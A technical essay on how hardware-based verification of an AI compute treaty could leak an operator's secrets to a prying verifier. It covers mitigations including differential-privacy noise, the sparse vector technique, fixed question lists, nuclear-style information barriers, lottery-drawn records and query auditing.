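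Flipping verdicts also doesn't hide the questions. *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of searching for a number from 1 to 16 by repeatedly halving the range. If the number is 3, the questions are whether it is greater than 8, 4, 2 and 3, and anyone who sees only these questions can tell that the number is 3 or 4. A third state that intercepted a verifier's questions to a chip could learn the job's size in the same way. The paper suggests running the last part of the search on several parts of the range at once, with the extra parts as decoys, which hides the result from an eavesdropper but not from the verifier.

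### How the guarantee wears out

Differential privacy measures how much the randomized answer can reveal about the hidden data. The answer is "fail" 75% of the time if the true verdict is "fail" and 25% of the time if it is "pass", so changing the data can change the probability of either answer by at most a factor of three. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this factor, ε, which is ln 3 here, or about 1.1. The guarantee covers any change to the operator's data because the data affect the answer only through one verdict.

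The protection weakens with each further answer about the same secret. A verifier who thinks it equally likely that a secret project does or does not exist can be 75% sure after one "fail", 90% sure after two and 96% sure after three. The factors multiply, so the values of ε add up. After ten answers, the total ε is about 11 and the combined factor is 59,049. Dwork and colleagues note in their work on reusable test sets that the ε values of differential privacy add up this way even when each question depends on earlier answers, though the guarantee weakens each time.

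To keep the total ε for 300 questions at ln 3, the chip would have to flip 49.9% of its verdicts, which would make them useless. A sharper calculation shows that the total can grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, provided that each answer reveals very little. This calculation doesn't help when the chip flips a quarter of its verdicts. If the chip flipped 47.5% of them, the total for 300 answers would be about 12 instead of 30 (allowing a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails), which still corresponds to a factor of e¹², or about 160,000.

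### What false verdicts cost

An honest verifier has to repeat questions too. In the table, the verifier wants to be right 95% of the time, whether it is searching for the job's size or checking one verdict. The figures for the search with flipped verdicts are averages from Burnashev and Zigangirov's formula.

| Chance that the chip flips a verdict | Most information per verdict | Questions to find the job's size | Questions to check one verdict |
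|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 32 | 3 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 81 | 9 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 490 | 65 |

Randomizing the answers slows an honest verifier about as much as a prying one. At 25% noise, the prying verifier's search takes about eight times as many questions, and the honest verifier's check takes about nine times as many. At 40%, the noise slows the honest verifier more than the prying one.

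Noise weakens random audits more. Without it, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a 1% violation rate. With a quarter of the verdicts flipped, a fully compliant operator would fail about 75 of the 300 checks and use up a fail budget of 2 after eight questions on average. If the verifier checks each piece of work only once, it needs about 82,000 checks to tell a failure rate of 25.5% from one of 25%. If it can repeat questions, it can ask about each piece until "pass" leads by three or "fail" leads by eight. That takes about six questions per piece, or 1,800 in all, and works nearly as well as the original audit. The treaty would therefore have to let the verifier repeat its questions, but a prying verifier needs the same permission.

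False verdicts would also cause political trouble. If one site in 100 breaks the rules, a site that receives a "fail" has only about a 3% chance of being in violation. The verifier could hardly accuse anyone on that evidence, and a real violator could always blame the random noise. A compliant operator might ask the chip to release the true verdict to clear its name. Once compliant operators did this routinely, refusing would look like an admission of guilt, and the noise would no longer protect anyone.

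The chip could avoid false accusations by flipping verdicts in one direction only, changing a true "fail" to "pass" a quarter of the time but never changing a true "pass". This would protect the operator much less than flipping in both directions. A single "fail" would be conclusive, and five passes in a row would leave less than one chance in 1,000 that the true verdict was "fail". Each verdict could reveal up to 0.56 bits, three times as much as with flips in both directions.

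### Blurring the measurement

It is better to add the randomness before comparing the total with the limit. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2006) introduced the standard method. A trusted server calculates the true answer and adds random noise, whose typical size depends on how much the protected information could change the answer. A compliance chip could add such noise to its total, compare the result with the limit and release only the verdict.

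Suppose a treaty limits a site to 10²⁶ training operations, and the chip adds noise with a scale of 10²⁴, or 1% of the limit. The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error larger than x times the scale, in either direction, is e⁻ˣ.

| Site's total as a share of the limit | Chance of a "fail" |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.002% |
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 101% | 82% |
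| 105% | 99.7% |
| 150% | All but certain |

A site that is 50% over the limit would wrongly pass about once in 10²² questions, and a site that stays 5% below the limit would rarely get a false "fail". False verdicts are common only when the total is within a few percent of the limit. Violations matter least in that range, and an operator can choose to stay out of it.

The noise makes small differences hard to detect. If two possible totals differ by 10²³ operations, a tenth of the noise scale, ε is at most 0.1 per question, so neither verdict is more than 11% more likely under one total than under the other. Even with the threshold near the total, the verifier would need about 1,100 questions to tell them apart reliably. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. With a cap of 300 questions, the smallest difference the verifier could reliably detect is about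 2 × 10²³ operations, which is one day's work for the undisclosed job.

The job as a whole is too large for the noise to hide, because its 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations are 48 times the noise scale. If the verifier can move the threshold, its first eight or so questions work almost as they did without noise, because most of the thresholds are far from the total. Close to the total, the verdicts are nearly random, but the verifier can keep asking there and find the threshold at which "pass" and "fail" are equally common. By a rough calculation, 17 more questions would give the size to within 1% either way. Toxicologists face much the same problem when they look for the dose of a poison that kills half the animals in a group. Karp and Kleinberg first studied the general version, in which the chance of each answer changes gradually from one position to the next, in 2007. Gretta and Price found that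 Karp and Kleinberg's methods take more questions than simple repetition at any practical size, and that their own method takes fewer once there are more than about 1,000 positions.

Noise of this size wouldn't hide the job's location either. Each of the job's eight pods has performed 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the noise scale. A verifier could add chips of known activity to its question and set the threshold halfway between the totals expected with and without the pod's work. It would then be wrong about whether a pod ran the job only 2.5% of the time. Hiding the whole job in one answer would take noise about as large as the job. A site 50% over the limit would then pass about 18% of the time, and a site at half the limit would fail just as often, which is not much better than randomly flipping verdicts.

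### Charging only for "fail" answers

If the chip randomizes each answer separately, the values of ε add up over all the questions, even when almost every verdict is "pass". The sparse vector technique avoids most of this increase. Thresholdout, the method for reusing test sets, relies on the same idea. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) gives a version that would work as follows on a compliance chip.

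1. Before the first question, the chip draws one random amount and keeps it secret. It adds this amount to every threshold.
2. For each question, it draws a fresh random amount and adds it to the measured total.
3. It compares the two blurred numbers and releases "pass" or "fail".
4. After a fixed number of "fails", it stops answering.

The total ε is then the same however many questions end in "pass". Suppose someone changed one item of the hidden data, and this could raise any total by at most Δ. If the secret amount added to the thresholds were also higher by Δ, every question that passed before would be at least as likely to pass. A secret amount that is higher by Δ is almost as likely as the original, so the passes together add only the ε needed to hide this one shift, whether there are three or 3,000 of them. The same shift cannot also hide the "fails", because they would need the thresholds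 to move the other way. Each "fail" has to rely on the fresh noise in its own total and adds to ε, so the chip has to limit their number.

The sparse vector technique allows a different threshold for each question, so it also covers a verifier that moves the threshold. Its usefulness depends on what the operator wants to protect. Suppose the operator wants to hide what one pod did on one day, with a total ε of 1, a fail budget of 2 and 300 questions. A pod in this job performs 2.5 × 10²² operations a day. With 95% probability, every verdict is then correct as long as the total number of operations is more than about 2% of the 10²⁶ limit away from the threshold. If the chip instead blurred all 300 answers independently and added up their values of ε, the margin would have to be about 65% of the limit. Hiding everything that one pod did in 240 days would require a margin of about five times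 the limit even with the sparse vector technique, and the verdicts would be useless.

The technique is also easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions, including their own and one from a textbook, and found that the other four gave less privacy than claimed. One released the blurred total along with each "fail". Two had no limit on the number of "fails", and one of these also added no noise to the totals. The fourth added too little noise for the number of "fails" it allowed. Some of these versions came with proofs, and an earlier paper that had identified errors in several of them itself contained a mistaken proof. A treaty should not rely on a new variant just because one side's experts have approved it.

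### Noise that stays the same

A verifier can average out fresh noise by repeating a question. The obvious defence is to give the same noisy answer each time. Diffix, the commercial database product that Cohen and Nissim attacked, did this with what its designers called "sticky" noise. It used the question to calculate a seed, a starting number that always produces the same "random" noise.

*Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes a version of the product that adds two layers of noise for each condition in a question. The seed of the static layer depends only on the condition, such as "age = 37", so the same condition always adds the same amount. This stops a questioner from splitting a group in many different ways and averaging the sums. The seed of the dynamic layer also depends on which people the whole question selects, so two questions that differ by one person get different noise, which protects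 against comparing such pairs.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits the dynamic layer. Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode, and the attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode don't have HIV, then asks again, excluding people aged 37. If Bob has HIV, neither question counts him, so both select the same people. The layers of noise they share are then identical and cancel when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob doesn't have HIV, the two questions select different people and the noise doesn't cancel. The size of the leftover noise therefore suggests whether Bob has HIV. On four sets of realistic data, this attack was right in 64% to 69% of cases.

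A second attack rewords the questions to get fresh noise. The attacker adds a condition that makes no difference, such as "age at least 15" in a question about 23-year-olds. The system selects the same people but treats the condition as new. After about ten such rewordings, the attacker checks whether the gap between the paired answers stays nearly constant or varies widely. Gadotti and colleagues guessed the secret correctly for 91% to 97% of the people they targeted, using a median of 304 questions per person. A shorter version needed at most 32 questions. It could target 55% of the people and guessed correctly for 92% of those. Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own copy of Diffix, built from its published description.

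Cohen and Nissim attacked the real product without rewording any questions. Each question selected a different subset of customers, so there were no repeated questions for sticky noise to guard against. In their simulations with 100 records and 2,550 questions, the typical error in each answer had to reach about 7 before the attack got more than 5% of the records wrong. Aircloak, the maker of Diffix, said that two teams in its competition had made successful attacks and that it had introduced fixes for both. Cohen and Nissim were one of those teams, but they had not examined the fixes when they wrote their paper. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that no longer lets the questioner specify which people an answer should include, but the paper also discusses ways around this restriction when a database contains identifiers made of random characters.

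The verifier could reword a question by raising the threshold by a millionth, moving the start of the time window by an hour, or adding an idle pod to the set. If the seed depended on the wording, each change would give fresh noise. If it depended on the records behind the question, the verifier could compare the answers with and without a pod, and matching noise would suggest that the pod had been idle. The chip could also try to detect and ignore pointless additions, but Gadotti and colleagues warn that such filtering can itself reveal something, and here ignoring a pod would reveal that it had been idle.

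A chip could instead add noise to the records once, before anyone asks a question, and calculate every verdict from the noisy records. Further questions would then neither remove the noise nor increase ε. But the errors add up when a question covers many pods. Suppose the chip added noise of 6 × 10²⁴ operations to each pod's total, about as much as one of the job's pods performed. For a question about all 1,024 pods, the typical error would be about 2.7 × 10²⁶, nearly three times the limit.

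Sticky noise works better if the verifier can't reword its questions. If a treaty allowed only questions about fixed halls, calendar months and one threshold, the system could store one blurred total for each hall and month, and one for the whole site. Even then, the noise would hide only small differences. The verifier could still tell which hall contained a large job if the threshold was low enough for the job to affect the verdict.

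### Who supplies the chance

Neither side can be allowed to supply the random numbers alone. An operator that controlled them could make the noise turn every "fail" into a "pass". A verifier that knew them could undo every flip and blur and see the true verdicts. The chip could instead combine secret numbers from both sides, as in the lottery that picks records for random audits.

Blurred verdicts are harder to check than a lottery, though. After a lottery, both sides can reveal their numbers and repeat the draw. Revealing the numbers used to blur a verdict would expose the noise and therefore the true verdict, so the chip would have to erase them or keep them secret for as long as the operator's data needed protection. Disputes would then be hard to settle, because neither an operator contesting a "fail" nor a verifier doubting a "pass" could find out whether the noise had caused it.

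The two sides could check a sample instead. Suppose each side sends the chip 2,000 numbers, and the chip combines them into 2,000 seeds and publishes a fingerprint of each. The two sides then choose 1,000 seeds at random. The chip reveals these, and both sides check that it used their numbers correctly. The chip uses the other 1,000 seeds for real questions. If someone had tampered with ten of the 2,000 seeds, the chance that the sample included none of them would be less than one in 1,000. The sample would show that the chip had prepared its seeds properly, but not that it used them properly afterwards.

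Trial questions about invented records, whose true answers both sides know, could test the rest of the process. Reliably detecting that a chip was flipping 20% of its verdicts instead of 25% would take about 750 of these questions. But a chip might be rigged to detect the invented records and work correctly only on them, so both sides would also need to inspect its software. Tests alone are a poor way to find errors in the sparse vector technique, because a faulty version can give normal-looking answers.

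*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a project that checks such software more strictly by having a computer verify every step of the privacy proofs. It includes a proof for the sparse vector technique, but for a version in which the questions don't depend on earlier answers. A prying verifier chooses its questions based on earlier answers, so a treaty would need a proof that covers this case. The proof would also have to cover the arithmetic on the actual chip. Computers round numbers, and careless rounding can make an output possible for one set of records but impossible for another that differs in a single item. Anyone who saw that output would know for certain which of the two sets the chip held, however much noise it had added.

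## Does it help to settle the questions in advance?

Counters and noise leave the verifier free to choose its questions. A treaty could take that choice away instead. Both sides would settle the questions before the hardware looked at any records, and no verdict could then affect the next question. Negotiators could write a list of questions into the treaty, require both sides to sign each question, or have a lottery pick the records for a fixed test. (The worked figures for chips are again illustrations and come from no published design.)

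### A list in the treaty

Suppose a treaty allows only two questions, whether a site's total training since the treaty began is below 10²⁵ operations and whether it is below 10²⁶. The hardware answers both on the first day of each month. Over two years the verifier receives 48 verdicts, but they can form only 325 different transcripts. A running total never falls, so each answer changes from "pass" to "fail" at most once, and the answer for the lower threshold changes no later than the answer for the higher one. The 48 verdicts therefore carry at most about 8.3 bits.

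Even 8.3 bits can be useful to a rival. If the undisclosed job began after the treaty took effect, it crosses the lower threshold on its 50th day and the higher one on its 500th. The verifier then knows that the site performed 9 × 10²⁵ operations in about 450 days, give or take a month. From this it can calculate the job's speed to within about 7% and roughly the month in which the job started. But the search takes more than 16 months, and the operator could have predicted its result before signing. When the list of questions is fixed in advance, an operator can run every question on its own records and plans, see what the verdicts would reveal, and ask for different questions if that is too much.

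A list of questions agreed in advance protects the operator only if the operator has read and understands it. The list should contain only plain thresholds on totals for whole calendar months, because the answers to questions about digits would reveal the job's size even if the list were fixed.

*Make Up Your Mind* (Bun, Steinke and Ullman, 2016) distinguishes three ways of questioning a system that protects its data with differential privacy. The system's task is easiest when it receives all the questions in one batch, harder when the questioner settles them in advance but reveals them one at a time, and hardest when the questioner chooses each one after seeing earlier answers.

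The middle arrangement could suit tests that the verifier wants to keep secret. The verifier would write its tests before the first verdict and give the operator a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. When the verifier later revealed a test, the operator would check it against its fingerprint. This would prevent the operator from preparing its models for a test it had not seen, and the verifier from rewriting a test in response to earlier verdicts. The operator would still need the right to read each test and refuse it before the hardware ran it, because a fingerprint does not reveal what a test does.

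### Devices that answer one question

Nuclear arms control has produced equipment that is limited to questions settled in advance. An inspector can check that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Cankaya cites two systems that keep the measurement behind an "information barrier". CIVET analyses the detector's data with software that the two sides developed together, on simple hardware that both can inspect, and gives inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

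Negotiators also agreed on thresholds beforehand. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The equipment would test whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons-grade material and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum, then show a green or red light. They never put the equipment into regular use.

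The fixed minimum keeps the exact mass secret. If an inspector knew only that a container held between 1 and 9 kilograms of plutonium and could move the minimum, ten tests would give the mass to within 10 grams. When the minimum is fixed and the mass is well above it, a second test of the same container reveals almost nothing more. Radiation measurements vary a little, so a mass close to the minimum would sometimes turn the light red. If the typical error were 5% and the mass were 5% above the minimum, 100 repeated tests would give the mass to within about 1.5%. A chip that counts operations exactly gives the same answer every time, so it doesn't have this problem.

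A device that answers only one question can also be simple enough to inspect. Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely minimal circuits. An AI treaty could use similarly simple hardware if its questions only required adding up operations and comparing the sum with a limit, but not if they required re-running a large model.

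Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have a similar problem, because a sample from a chemical plant may reveal trade secrets. They analyse samples with an instrument that records a pattern for each substance. Their software, AMDIS, can run in a restricted mode that compares these patterns with a database of treaty-relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. An inspector can learn that a sample contains a nerve agent but not which solvent the plant uses. The answer can carry more than one bit, since the database has many entries, but the inspector can't add an entry during a visit.

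### Questions that both sides sign

A treaty could leave the questions open and require both sides to approve each one. In Rowstron's prototype, the verifier makes up its questions during the audit. In *Auditor-in-a-Box*, Rinberg (2026) has the two sides agree on the whole procedure first. They write a "Plan" that lists the inputs, steps and outputs, and both sign it. Each step is either code, which they sign word for word, or an instruction to a named open-source language model. The Plan runs inside a trusted execution environment, which proves to both sides that it is running the agreed program. A final filter can limit the output to one bit per run.

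In Rinberg's main example, an AI company wants to check its customers' conversations for misuse. The company stores the conversations encrypted, and only the secure hardware holds the key. When the company submits a question, the first stage of the Plan compares it with the agreed monitoring policy. If the question falls outside the policy, nothing else runs. Otherwise, it goes to the language model, and the last stage removes personal details and withholds results about very small groups. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) presents the same kind of protocol and requires both parties to sign again for any change of scope.

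Rinberg released a working version that runs in real secure hardware. In its worked example, the company may ask only what percentage of a user's conversations concern work, and it receives totals for groups of at least three. The demonstration shows that such a protocol can run from start to finish, but it provides little evidence about security. Anyone can sign in as both parties and read each side's data, and Rinberg notes that no counterparty who wanted to break the guarantees has tested it.

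The two sides in this example sign a scope, so the company still writes its own questions within it. A treaty that copied this arrangement might approve "questions about the size of training runs". That scope would cover every threshold in the ten-question search for the job's size, and the limit of one bit per run would not stop the search. A treaty should therefore require both signatures on each exact question, not just on the scope. That would give the operator a veto, so the treaty also needs a list of questions that neither side may refuse to sign.

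Appeals can bring adaptive questioning back. If the model wrongly flags a conversation, Rinberg's scheme lets the flagged party correct the data or propose a second question whose answer would clear it. The hardware evaluates both inside the box and records successful and failed appeals in a public ledger, so a cheat who keeps editing a record until it passes leaves a trail. In a treaty, the verifier could abuse this process too. It could train the model to raise a false alarm whenever the operator's code used a certain technique. The operator would win the appeal, but the verifier would already have learned about the technique from the alarm. Using several models from different countries and requiring a majority to agree would make this harder.

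### Drawing records by lot

Cankaya's design is the most complete attempt to separate the collection of evidence from the verifier's questions about it. The verifier still has some choice in most of its five steps.

| Step | What happens | What the verifier can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Network taps send out fingerprints of all traffic, and the operator keeps the traffic itself | Nothing, once both sides have agreed how the taps group the data |
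| Challenge | The verifier names some fingerprints, and the operator must supply the matching records | Which records, when, and how many |
| Evaluation | Each side's computers re-run the work and screen it | The screening program, which the room can receive at any time |
| Cross-check | The computers compare their verdicts | Whether its own computers give a false result |
| Release | The operator's equipment forwards the agreed result, by default only the challenged fingerprints | Nothing |

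The operator is bound by its commitment before it knows which records the verifier will want. The taps treat the traffic as a stream of bytes without interpreting it. The operator recomputes each fingerprint to confirm that the taps have sent nothing else. The fingerprints hide the contents of the traffic, but their number may reveal its volume. If each fingerprint covers a fixed number of bytes, the verifier could see when the site is busy unless the operator adds dummy traffic.

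The verifier issues the challenge, so removing its choice would require a lottery that combines a secret number from each side. Each side would first publish a fingerprint of its number and reveal the number only after both fingerprints were public. Whoever revealed second would know the result first and might refuse to go on, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a failed check. The operator should commit to its records before the draw, because otherwise it could prepare clean records for the numbers it knew would come up.

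Drawing records at random protects secrets only if the test is also fixed beforehand. A screening program written to look for an unreleased training method would reveal information about that method whichever records were drawn. Both sides should therefore sign the program, which the operator already has, before the draw.

Even with a good random draw, the verifier's computers can still block a verdict. Cankaya tries to remove innocent causes of disagreement so that a deliberate fault stands out. Even without tampering, two computers can get slightly different results from the same calculation, because AI chips round numbers and the total depends on the order in which they add them. He wants the operator to record the exact model weights, type of chip, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes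 while a model is serving users. With these details, every computer in the room should reproduce the output bit for bit, and the parties could agree on a smaller allowance for faults.

A lottery can't enforce a limit on total training because that requires adding up all the records, so the treaty still has to settle thresholds and dates for that kind of rule.

### Refusing a question because of earlier answers

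If a treaty doesn't settle all the questions in advance, the hardware could check each new question against all the earlier answers and refuse it if the combination would reveal too much. Database researchers call this query auditing.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example of why yes/no data need special care. Suppose four pods are each either training (1) or idle (0), and the hardware reveals three counts: one pod is training among X, Y and W, one among Y and Z, and one among X and Z. Many combinations would fit if the hidden values could be any numbers, but only one fits if each must be 0 or 1. X and Y must be equal, since each is the opposite of Z. They can't both be 1, because the first count would then be at least 2. So X and Y are idle, and W and Z are training.

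In *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2003), Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan studied how hard it is to detect such combinations when the hidden data are yes/no values and the answers are counts. They found an efficient method for questions about ranges along one line, such as consecutive months, but showed that the problem is computationally intractable in general, even for two-dimensional ranges, such as certain halls in certain months. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) worked out which classes of statistical questions a system can audit efficiently. If a plausible conjecture holds, all the others are "coNP-complete", which means that the known methods can take impractically long on large cases. These theorems concern exact counts, so applying them to verdicts is an inference, but a verdict that compares a sum with a limit combines hidden values in much the same way.

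Kleinberg and his co-authors also found a cautious test that is easier to apply. If every training pod has an idle partner that appears in exactly the same questions, swapping the two wouldn't change any answer, so nobody can tell which is which. This helps explain why questions about fixed halls hide the status of individual pods. The answers don't reveal any pod's status in a hall with at least one training pod and one idle pod, but they may reveal every pod's status in a hall that is entirely busy or entirely idle.

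This test depends on the hidden data, so a refusal based on it can also reveal information. Shmatikov credits Nissim with an example. A questioner asks for the sum of three numbers, receives 15, and then asks for the largest. The system refuses because the answer would reveal a hidden value. That can happen only if the largest is 5, which means all three are 5, so the refusal reveals every number. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim developed the general point in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), that refusals are safe if the questioner could have predicted them from the earlier questions and answers alone.

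The same thing can happen with compliance verdicts. Suppose the hardware must not let the verifier learn the undisclosed job's size more precisely than to within a factor of two. After two questions, the verifier knows that the size is between 3.16 and 17.8, in units of 10²⁵ operations. It now asks whether the size is below 5. The true verdict is "pass", which would narrow the range to between 3.16 and 5, a factor of only 1.6. A careless system would withhold this verdict because the range is too narrow. But it would have released a "fail", which leaves a range from 5 to 17.8, so the verifier can conclude from the refusal that the verdict was "pass".

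A safe system refuses a threshold if either verdict would narrow the range too far. It would refuse a threshold of 5 whatever the job's size, and would accept only thresholds between 6.3 and 8.9. If the verifier chose 7.5, it would receive a "pass" and know that the size was between 3.16 and 7.5. The system would then refuse every further threshold, because at least one verdict would reveal too much. The verifier could have predicted these refusals, so it would learn nothing from them.

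A rule of this kind uses only the transcript, so each side can apply it on its own computers without trusting the chip. But it refuses more often than a rule that looks at the data. If it had to protect the status of every pod, it would refuse every question about whether a group contains a training pod, because a "pass" would reveal that no pod in the group is a training pod. Kenthapadi and his co-authors also considered a weaker aim, which lets answers shift the odds about a hidden value, but only slightly. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a later method that avoids the leak from refusals and handles a mix of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

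A query auditor can also miss leaks through settings it doesn't track. The verifier found the job's size by changing the length of the time window while keeping the threshold fixed, so an auditor that checked only thresholds would have allowed all 18 questions. A query auditor also has no record of what the verifier has learned from satellites, defectors or an ally's questions.

### Changing the list without reopening the search

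An operator that knows the questions in advance can plan around them. It can spread a training run across two reporting periods, or move work into a category that the test doesn't count. Cankaya expects that totals such as a model's training compute, or the ratio of training to other work, would not be enough to stop covert AI development. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which adds no training operations. That is another reason he wants screening software that can change.

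Even an accurate list soon needs revision. If the compute used for the largest training runs doubles every six months, as Ansari reports, these runs would reach a limit set at ten times today's largest in about 20 months.

The safest changes are ones the parties have already agreed to allow. A treaty could let its governing body choose thresholds only from a coarse menu, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 in units of 10²⁵ operations. Even if the verifier got an answer at every threshold, it would learn only that the undisclosed job's size was between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If each question could cover only a calendar month and one of 16 fixed halls, the same menu would allow 960 questions a year. The job would pass all of them, because it performs at most 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a month, which is below the lowest threshold. The operator can check this before signing by assuming that the verifier will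 ask every question on the menu.

Opoku and Banahene apply a similar idea to audits of artificial data. They fix the audit before opening the confidential sample, but allow the auditor to make changes afterwards from a list written in advance. The margins of error grow slowly as the list gets longer. By their formula, an audit of 35 checks at 95% confidence would have margins about 28% wider with 100 permitted variations than with one, and about 70% wider with a million. Their guarantee covers the accuracy of the results, not secrecy, but it shows that some flexibility can come with little loss of precision if the parties list the options first.

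No list agreed in advance can cover every change, because researchers will invent new training methods. For changes not on the list, the simplest rule is that a new question covers only records made after both sides have signed it. The verifier then can't use the new question to continue an old search, although it can still check a running job's records from that day on. The drawback is that the verifier can't use better software to find old violations. A treaty could allow that if a lottery picked the old records and the operator had signed the new program.

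Before adopting any change, the parties could also apply the rule for safe refusals. They would work out what each possible answer to the new question would reveal when combined with all past verdicts, and reject the question if any answer would reveal more than the treaty allows. This would catch a series of small threshold changes that each looked reasonable alone.

The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that changes to a treaty's lists may come late. The convention took effect in 1997, and its members first agreed to change its lists of chemicals in November 2019, after attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The changes took effect in June 2020. The attack was still illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. An AI treaty could likewise ban more than its automatic checks can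 detect and leave the rest to human inspectors. The convention lets any member request an inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the first 25 years.
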